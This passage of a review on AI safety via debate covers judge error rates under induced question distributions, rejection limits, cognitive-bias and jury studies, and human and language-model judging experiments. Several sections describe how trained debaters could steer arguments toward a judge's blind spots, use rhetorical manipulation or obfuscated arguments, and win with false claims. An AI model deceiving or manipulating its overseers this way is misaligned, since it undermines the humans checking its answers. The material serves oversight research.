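The fraction ε depends on the question distribution μ, and Irving considers two candidates for μ. The natural distribution is the mix of questions that people normally meet. The induced distribution is the mix that trained debaters bring to the judge. A judge who is excellent on the natural distribution can still be terrible on the induced one.

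Suppose a judge gets 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. The debaters learn which kinds of question the judge gets wrong and draw half of their leaf questions from those 100. The judge now gets at least 50 percent of the debaters' questions wrong, or 50.5 percent if the other half is a fair sample of ordinary questions. The judge's abilities haven't changed, but each of the 100 questions now comes up about 100 times as often as each of the others.

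A researcher who measured this judge on ordinary questions would correctly report 99 percent accuracy, but that figure would be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy in the debates. The "relevant distribution" in the safety case has to be the induced distribution, because its questions produce the rewards.

Designers may not know the natural distribution of questions at all, but they can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions the trained debaters ask. They can do this only after training, though, and the distribution may change again if they replace the judge or correct the errors they found. The record also doesn't show whether the judge answered the questions correctly.

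Bob's power to replace answers offers some protection. If the designers measure his limit against the 10,000 ordinary questions, he can reject exactly the 100 that the judge gets wrong, no matter how often Alice asks them. But he has to know which 100 they are, and the designers have to know the natural distribution well enough to enforce the limit.

The natural distribution also creates a problem for honest debaters, which the computer engineer Wei Dai raised in a comment on the post. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that correctly answers whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of questions about programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can reject all of those. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. Wei Dai assumed that Bob chooses what to reject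 after seeing the debate question, and asked whether that assumption was right.

The same thing could happen with human judges in any specialised subject. If only 40 of the 10,000 ordinary questions concern fishing law, Bob can reject all 40 and still have 60 rejections left, so Alice can't win a debate about fishing law by asking the judge about it. Bob could also reject any number of questions that people never normally ask, because they have zero weight in the natural distribution.

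Measuring the limit only against the 40 questions about fishing law would help Alice. If all 40 are equally likely, each is 2.5 percent of the total, so a 1 percent limit wouldn't let Bob reject any. But this would require a far stronger assumption about the judge, who would have to get all 40 right to keep an error rate below 1 percent on them. In this example, the designers can either give Bob so much power that true claims fail or assume a judge who makes no mistakes.

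### A stand-in for Bob's classifier

Bob also has to choose R before the argument begins, and R must give a decision for every question that anyone might ask, so in practice no debater could write it out.

Irving adapts the cross-examination method in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. After the debaters receive the question, the system saves a copy of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff. Anyone who wants to know whether R rejects a question asks Cliff. The system resets Cliff before each question so that earlier questions can't influence him. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where Cliff was saved, so they should be able to predict his decisions.

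Before the debate starts, the system checks Cliff by asking him about a sample of questions drawn from μ. If he is allowed to reject at most 1 percent of questions, he should reject about ten or fewer in a sample of 1,000. If he rejected 30, he would clearly have broken the rule. During the debate, Bob may replace the judge's answer whenever Cliff rejects the question.

Cliff has to judge each question without knowing how the debate will go. To be useful, he must already have worked out where Alice's argument might exploit the judge, which could require thinking through much of the debate in advance. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves from one claim to the next, but doesn't know how to do this. One might try giving each branch of the argument its own share of the permitted rejections, but the judge can face the same question in different branches, so their shares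 overlap.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wants experiments to check the assumption, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has the right answers, so researchers can't count how many of those questions the judge gets wrong.

The first of Irving's two replies is that people can often answer more accurately with more resources, such as more time or a team with more expertise. If researchers know μ, they can sample questions, have a careful team answer them and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees.

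Comparing the judge's answers with those of a team of careful experts would detect errors that come from haste or ignorance, but it would miss errors that the team shares with the judge. If an ordinary judge is wrong on 5 of every 100 questions and the team makes the same mistake on 4 of them, the comparison would suggest an error rate ε of 1 percent instead of 5. The errors it misses would also be the most useful to a dishonest debater, since even careful experts don't notice them.

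Irving's second reply is that designers could increase ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce it slightly. He admits that this "isn't amazing" but expects that designers will have to set several safety parameters this way.

This procedure finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which need not match how often the judge is wrong. If the system becomes useless at an ε above 1 percent but the judge errs on 3 percent of questions, the designers will choose about 1 percent and the guarantee won't apply. The method is still better than assuming an error-free judge, because Bob can correct some of the mistakes, but the designers can't use it to find out whether he can correct enough of them.

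### Does style change the verdict?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 study from Brown University, tested whether human judges make one kind of systematic error, changing their verdict because of how a debater argues even when the underlying facts stay the same.

The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges read only the six-turn debate, in which each side introduced the case, made its accusation and then replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

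The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to one of four biases: giving early information too much weight, preferring longer arguments, failing to notice faulty reasoning, and trusting technical language. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, with two versions for each combination of bias and side. With one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates in total.

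The researchers tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if the change moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The results therefore cover only manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect on people.

The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 participants for reading implausibly fast or failing a question about the story. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by identifying the culprit.

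| Debate | Judges | Share choosing the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

Manipulation moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an estimated average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half of the 17-point gap between the last two rows. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but with only about 75 judges for each, none was statistically significant on its own.

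The average combines two unequal effects. Manipulating the second speaker's arguments reduced support for the first speaker by 21 points compared with the unaltered debates, while manipulating the first speaker's arguments did not increase that support. The statistical model assumes an equal effect in both directions, so it predicts that 61 percent of judges in unaltered debates would choose the first speaker's suspect, but 70.8 percent did. With only 72 judges in that group, chance could explain part of the difference. Still, the evidence that manipulation can help is much clearer for the second speaker than for the first.

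The debates also did little to help judges find the truth. About 52 percent of all the judges identified the culprit, which is close to chance, and the figure was about the same for unaltered debates. The experiment therefore measured how style affects judges who had found little else in the debate to guide them. Style might sway judges less when they have good reasons for a verdict.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The study attributes this difference to speaking order, but each story kept the same order throughout. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", which were also the two easiest stories for the judges who explained their verdicts. With only four stories, the effects of speaking order and difficulty can't be separated.

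The judges were poor at recognising manipulation. Afterwards, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49 percent of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30 percent correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges chose that side's suspect less often than the others did (48 percent compared with 63 percent), but they were no better at finding the culprit, perhaps because some discounted a manipulated argument for the right answer. Judges who said they were familiar with the bias were just as likely to follow it, and those who felt very confident were right less than half the time.

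Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, according to their written explanations, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Nearly all of that advantage came from "The Diamond Necklace", where the physical clue pointed to the culprit. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from manipulation, since 69 percent of those who did so chose the manipulated side's suspect.

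Judges who looked for inconsistencies seemed more resistant. Only two of the eight (25 percent) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 63 percent of the other judges. However, all eight had read the same story, and the sample was very small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 25 percent figure runs from about 3 to 65 percent, so the result is compatible with no protection.

The study shows that some human judges can be influenced this way, at least in short detective puzzles. It doesn't show how often debaters would discover such methods on their own, because the researchers told the models what to do. Every judge also faced the same manipulations, whereas debaters in training could try many more approaches and keep whichever worked on a particular judge.

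### Would several judges make fewer mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to take a majority vote among several people. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, describes the Condorcet jury theorem, under which adding reviewers makes the group more accurate if they judge independently and each is right at least half of the time.

In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), the cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed using juries, which he calls debate-by-jury. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

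Suppose five jurors vote independently and each is wrong 30 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens 16 percent of the time. If a shared bias raises each juror's error rate to 60 percent on some question, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for juries of different sizes. In the last column, jurors never err on half the questions and err 60 percent of the time on the other half.

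| Jurors | Each errs 30% of the time on every question | Each errs 60% of the time on every question | Each errs 0% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 34% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% | 42% |

In the first and last columns, an individual juror has the same average error rate of 30 percent. In the first, a jury of 25 makes almost no mistakes. In the last, a jury of that size is wrong more often than a single juror, because on the difficult half its chance of error is 85 percent, compared with 60 percent for one juror. A researcher who knew only each juror's average accuracy couldn't tell which of these juries the debaters faced.

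Training would make the last case even worse, because debaters who learned to ask only about the difficult half would move the jury from the last column to the middle one. A larger jury would then increase their chance of winning with a false claim.

A modest shared bias can have this effect if the question is already close. Suppose each juror has a 45 percent chance of being wrong, and a manipulation like those in the detective experiment raises that chance by 8.6 percentage points. A five-person jury's chance of error rises from 41 percent to 57. Adding more jurors, which would have made the verdict more accurate before the manipulation, would now make it less accurate. If each juror had started with only a 20 percent chance of error, a majority vote would still have been useful after the same shift.

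A jury's value depends on its members making different mistakes. Choosing jurors with different training or backgrounds may help, but only if those differences affect the questions that debaters ask. A doctor and an engineer may disagree about medicine and still both trust the longer argument. Researchers could check whether jurors tend to get the same questions wrong, but they would need questions with known answers.

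Carro and colleagues found that voting helped panels of human judges, but their debaters defended assigned statements and could not train against the panel. They acknowledge that this tests a jury's average performance. They cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, for the view that the worst claims debaters can reach are crucial. To test a jury against those claims, researchers would need to train debaters to win its votes, then check whether the winning claims were true.

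## How is the competence of human judges tested?

Testing a judge against debaters trained to win requires AI systems that can argue well in ordinary language, and no system could do so in 2019. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, therefore proposed all-human experiments in which two people debate a question and a third judges, while the experimenters already know the answer. These experiments involve no machine learning, so social scientists could start immediately, and AI researchers could apply the lessons later.

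Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. This is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win, because few experts have practised lying about their own subject, and a judge who catches an amateur liar may still believe a skilled one. The experimenters therefore have to train the debaters before testing the judge, for instance by letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. Even then, the debaters may have missed a more convincing lie.

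The task must also have a plausible false answer, a true answer that the judge doesn't know in advance, and a full proof too long to fit in the debate. The judge must still be able to check some facts. Another difficulty is that people give themselves away when they lie. In the game where debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, a judge could ask each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest debater would describe the picture while the liar struggled to invent details. The judge would find the truth, but the same trick might not work on an AI system.

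Irving and Askell also describe informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the judge took little part, misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a certain logic problem, the judge asked questions throughout. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two debates are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a good judge has to tell the debaters what is still unclear.

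The rest of Irving and Askell's agenda concerns the judges. They ask whether a person chosen at random is good enough and, if not, whether researchers can identify good judges, preferably without needing the right answers, or train people to judge better. They also ask whether someone who judges well in one field judges well in another. In his research on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. His work encouraged Irving and Askell to hope that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

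### What counts as competence

Accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50 percent. The highest achievable accuracy may be below 100 percent, because some questions are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong.

Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Researchers often summarise it as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70 percent confidence and gets 45 right (75 percent), and gives 40 verdicts at 95 percent confidence and gets 32 right (80 percent). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. A low ECE alone doesn't show that a judge is competent, since a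 judge who answers "50 percent" to every question and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

Researchers measure the judge's time in minutes, words or rounds of argument. Michael and colleagues give each judge a single score based on accuracy and confidence, minus 0.05 for every extra round.

All of these figures need a comparison condition. An accuracy of 84 percent is impressive if the judge would otherwise have had to guess, but not if the judge could have reached 90 percent by accepting whatever the AI system said.

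### Two experiments that found no gain

The first large tests with people used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid skilled writers to argue for competing answers and point to key quotations in the text. The judges' time limit was too short for them to read the whole text, which would take about 20 minutes. Human writers gave the method its best chance of working, because the language models of the time handled long texts badly.

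With only one turn of argument, neither side could reply to the other, so the same group added a second turn in *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (2022). According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

### An experiment that found one

Michael and colleagues used the same set of questions but hid the stories from the judges. They chose science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, and questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but all got right with unlimited time. The judges had little basis for preferring either answer before the debate, and in 91 percent of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent.

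The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The participants took no formal course in judging, but after every debate they learned the right answer and filled in a questionnaire about it. The researchers collected the data from February to August 2023. Besides debates and consultancies between people, they ran versions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued.

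| Who argued | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Judges' accuracy was ten points higher with human debate than with human consultancy, and within about nine points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5 percent. The debates were also about a third shorter. They revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, so judges weren't simply piecing the text together from quotations.

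The ten-point gain is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 0 to 21 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats the 250 verdicts as independent, although the same few people gave all of them and often judged several questions about the same story. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, when the group of debaters had changed somewhat, but they found similar results when they partly controlled for such differences.

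The judges look worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who reports 50 percent and stops at once scores −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. A judge who is right 78 percent of the time, as in the GPT-4 debates, could average −0.76 before the time penalty by always reporting 78 percent confidence. The actual average was −1.20, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of the difference. Most of the rest came from confident mistakes, which lower the average sharply because the scoring is logarithmic. A judge who is 99 percent sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6. Even in human debates, judges who claimed at least 95 percent confidence were right only 88 percent of the time.

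A consultant's skill mattered most when the consultant was lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Judges were less accurate, at 74 percent, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell from a clumsy lie which side GPT-4 was on, whereas an honest consultant never removed all their doubt. They infer a trend in which better debaters help judges and better consultants mislead them. The trend for consultants looks plausible, but the trend for debaters rests on the difference between 78 and 84 percent, which was not statistically significant.

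### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues also read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled each verdict with one or more causes.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
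| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

In a consultancy, the judge has to uncover what a dishonest consultant is hiding without help, and a more skilled liar would make this harder. In a debate, the liar's opponent can supply the missing evidence, and judges' errors were most often caused by the opponent failing to do so. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more capable debaters to reduce such errors, although they add that dishonest debaters would improve too.

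Requiring another round when a judge wants to stop after the first one, or immediately after changing sides, might prevent some errors. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped at one of these points, before the other debater could answer the deciding argument. But there were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so a third is about eight. The percentages also don't show how many correct verdicts came after a single round. If the share was the same among correct verdicts, stopping that early did not make mistakes more common.

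### Why did one group gain and the other not?

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they attribute their different result partly to longer debates, which continued until the judge chose to end them, and partly to a wider gap between what the debaters and the judge knew. A longer debate gives the honest side time to answer a lie. Hiding the text leaves more for the debaters to contribute, whereas even a good debate may add little if the judge can search the text for a few minutes.

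Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could also tell the debaters what they hadn't understood, and they learned from their own mistakes over many months. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a person who would otherwise have none, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts help more than one unreliable expert. Since judges in the second experiment began near 50 percent, debate must also have helped them compared with having no arguments. None of the studies varied these features one at a time with human judges, so we can't tell from the positive result which features a protocol needs.

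In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again used QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't see. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question and the answers. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had expected this trend but couldn't establish it with GPT-4. Their finding that AI debate was no better than AI consultancy now looks specific to one early model and how they prompted it. In their AI debates, 35 percent of the text that GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate.

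The judges of the science fiction debates had no prior opinions on the questions, and Michael and colleagues warned that strong beliefs might change the result. Later studies tested judges with prior beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many judges held strong beliefs. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern. Debate changed far more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong, while consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

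### Did the judge do anything at all?

In all the consultancies above, the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so a judge who always agreed would be right half the time. Real AI systems usually give their best answer, and researchers call a consultancy that works this way open consultancy. A judge who always agrees with a model that is right 90 percent of the time will be right equally often without having supervised anything, so open consultancy is a much harder comparison to beat.

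*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suspected that part of the improvement came from people simply agreeing with the model.

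When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of those answers, all to questions of factual knowledge, they found that people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People who hadn't consulted the model at all were the most accurate. This would make sense if people answered without the model when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

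A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if no one notices a flaw in an argument. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. Working alone, the person knows 30 answers and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 65. The model gets 70 percent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they get those 30 right plus 70 percent of the remaining 70, for a total of 79. The 9-point gain over the model comes entirely from the questions the person knows. If the model improves to 95 percent, the pair scores 96.5, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

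The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also disappeared on QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story they hadn't read, and so rarely knew an answer at first. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may account for some of the gain.

The researchers then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Very few people know much about all four. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each answer.

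| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who could chat with the model | 69% |
| People who could chat with the model and saw a one-turn debate | 73% |

The people who only chatted did significantly worse than the model they were consulting. Those who also saw a debate did not differ significantly from the model. These results don't show that the debate helped, because that would require comparing the two groups with each other (73 percent and 69 percent).

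### Sixteen hours of research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed judges with better tools. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had completed a trial version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, following the same procedure for every question.

1. The participant gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. The participant read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always.
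3. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into whether that answer was right.
4. The participant gave new probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI, and gave final ones.

The experiment therefore tested research advice rather than debate. The advice didn't help, since participants who received it were right 73 percent of the time and those who didn't were right 74 percent. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so the participants, who each did about 16 hours of research, were no more accurate than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

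Researching a question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction can justify a small increase in confidence. Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time, and a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should then raise their confidence from 75 to 79 percent. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 63 percent, because a fifth of the searches would expose the error and reduce confidence to zero. The participants' average rose instead, which suggests that they counted ordinary background facts as support. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

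Poor advice may have made things worse. Experts reviewed the research questions GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 questions it got wrong, and thought only 39 percent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of those would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to pursue. A model that hasn't identified the error in its own answer is poorly suited to helping someone else find it, whereas an opposing debater at least has an incentive to look for it.

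Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested simple forms of help on questions with two answers, and didn't test debates with several turns. But they also wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model. The gains over ordinary consultancy, including the ten points in the science fiction debates, don't meet that standard. Recchia also co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which studies debates in ordinary prose.

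### A good judge of what?

A judge who can find the lie in a debate about a short story may not be able to find it in a debate about surgery. Debates about a story mostly depend on facts that a debater can quote and anyone who can read will understand. In a debate about surgery, the judge may have all the relevant sentences and still not know what follows from them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the knowledge gap created by hiding a text from the judge, and that a gap in reasoning ability might produce different results.

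Judges can perform differently even on similar tasks. The judges in the Brown University experiment also had to work out what happened in stories they hadn't read, but only about 52 percent found the culprit. Each judged a single finished debate, so they couldn't ask questions or learn from earlier mistakes. The judges at New York University could do both, so their 84 percent accuracy is partly due to the protocol and their practice.

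Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to judge an argument from knowledge of its subject. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but they thought that skill in evaluating arguments might. Debate depends on this skill carrying over, because it is meant for questions where nobody can check the verdicts, which means a judge's record will always come from other questions. Carro and colleagues report that the benefits of debate appeared to carry over between related subtopics, but the evidence so far does not extend to different fields.

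Luck also makes it hard to identify the best judges. At New York University, the top two judges got all 36 of their debates right, but a few perfect records would be likely even if all the judges were equally good. A judge with an 84 percent chance of being right each time has a 25 percent chance of getting eight debates in a row right, and the judges averaged about eight debates each. If the top two judged 18 debates each, their records would be harder to explain by luck, though luck would still be possible because they were picked afterwards as the best two of 19. To find out whether they were better judges, researchers would have to test them on new debates, preferably about something other than science fiction.

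How competent a judge appears also depends on the debaters. Michael and colleagues admit that a dishonest strategy might exist that beats their protocol and that their debaters didn't find it. Obfuscated arguments may be one such strategy. Irving commented that later oversight experiments were too underpowered (too small or insensitive) to detect that problem. Judges can therefore achieve high accuracy in an experiment because they are good or because nobody tried the arguments that would have defeated them.

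### Protocols that still need human tests

Most of the protocols with the strongest theoretical guarantees have little or no evidence from human participants. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* says that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate empirically and calls for an experiment with human participants. Such an experiment would show whether people can do what the theory requires of the estimator. In the example about factoring, Bob has to give each of ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true while being certain that exactly one is false. People may find it hard to keep such probabilities consistent through several rounds, and an inconsistency earns Alice a reward whether or not she is right about the original question.

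UK AISI also asks whether anyone can replicate the benefit that Barnes and Christiano reported from cross-examination. More recent experiments, including the one at New York University, didn't use cross-examination. Human debaters can't return to an earlier state of mind. A test with AI debaters and human judges would avoid that problem, because researchers can restore a saved copy of a language model exactly.

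The theory assumes that small changes to a debate don't drastically change the verdict, but UK AISI knows of no earlier experiments on this with oversight protocols and people. Researchers could reword one claim without changing its meaning, show each version to a separate group of judges, and compare the verdicts. They wouldn't need to know the right answer, since two groups that reach opposite verdicts on the same argument can't both be correct. This would be one of the few tests of human judges that also work on the questions debate is intended for.

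## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

Experiments with human judges produce few verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged 896 debates and consultancies, spending about 11 minutes on each. Training a model through debate could easily require a million verdicts, which at that pace would take more than 90 people working full time for a year. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives cost and speed as its reasons for using language models as judges. Its 2024 experiments used about five million model calls.

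Researchers can also control a model judge in ways they can't control a person. They can choose a less able model, stop it from reasoning before it answers, or show it the same debate twice with one sentence changed, without it remembering the first reading.

### Three kinds of stand-in

The simplest stand-in is a model weaker than the debaters. Researchers assume that the gap between a small model and a large one is similar enough to the gap between a person and a more capable AI system, and they don't try to make the small model resemble a person. This is a strong assumption, because a small model may have been trained on more virology text than most people will ever read and still fail to follow a simple argument.

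Researchers can also tell a model to play a particular person, such as a retired man from a rural area who doubts that masks work. This adds prior beliefs that a model without a persona lacks. The approach depends on whether the model can predict how such a person would react to an argument, and whether it stays in the role when the debate gives it reasons to drop it.

The third option is to train a model on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Such a model could reproduce human errors that nobody has described. But it may become inaccurate once debaters learn to write unusual transcripts, as may any description of how people read ordinary ones. Designers would need new human verdicts to find out.

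*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* recommends training models to judge debates, a task that may be unfamiliar to them because developers mostly tune them to answer questions directly. The two studies that compare people with models used plain or prompted model judges, so neither tested judges trained for the task.

### What weak judges gained in 2024

The 2024 experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

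Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat direct answering when judges couldn't see the article, but they would have done better still by reading the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering. Debate helped these judges learn missing facts, but it did much less to make up for a lack of ability.

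The researchers also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges accepted the model's choice equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training on those verdicts would reinforce the model's wrong choices as much as its right ones. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

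### Judges with opposed beliefs

The 2024 paper called for studies with human judges as a comparison, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provided one. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks. The judges assessed the claim before and after three rounds of argument and could question the debaters.

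| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract lists improvements from debate of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, which are debate's leads over consultancy in final accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy but somewhat raised that of sceptics. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

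Consultancy did the most damage when the consultant was wrong and the judge was initially right. About half of these judges switched to the wrong answer. Judges were also poorly calibrated after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50 percent scores 0.25. The average was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate.

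The researchers then gave GPT-4o the participants' age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge debates in their place. The debaters knew the judge's persona in one version but not in another.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
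| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The persona judges were more accurate than the people they were supposed to imitate. The paper presents this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models, which is reasonable if the aim is a good overseer. But the extra accuracy is a defect when the aim is to find out how people would judge, because a persona that recognises a bad argument that the real person would accept will make the protocol look safer than it is.

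Two equally accurate judges can also make different mistakes. GPT-4o without a persona was right almost exactly as often as people were, but it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9 percent of debates. They would have agreed 58 percent of the time even if their errors had been unrelated. Assuming the accuracy figures cover the same debates, the model was wrong in slightly under half of the debates that people got wrong.

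Adding a persona reduced agreement slightly, to 66.1 percent. By the same calculation, persona judges shared only about three in ten of the human errors. In debate, then, the personas made GPT-4o a better judge but less like the human judges. In consultancy, they made it more like the human judges, raising agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. These figures would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often two people with similar beliefs agree about the same debate.

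### People and models reading the same kind of debate

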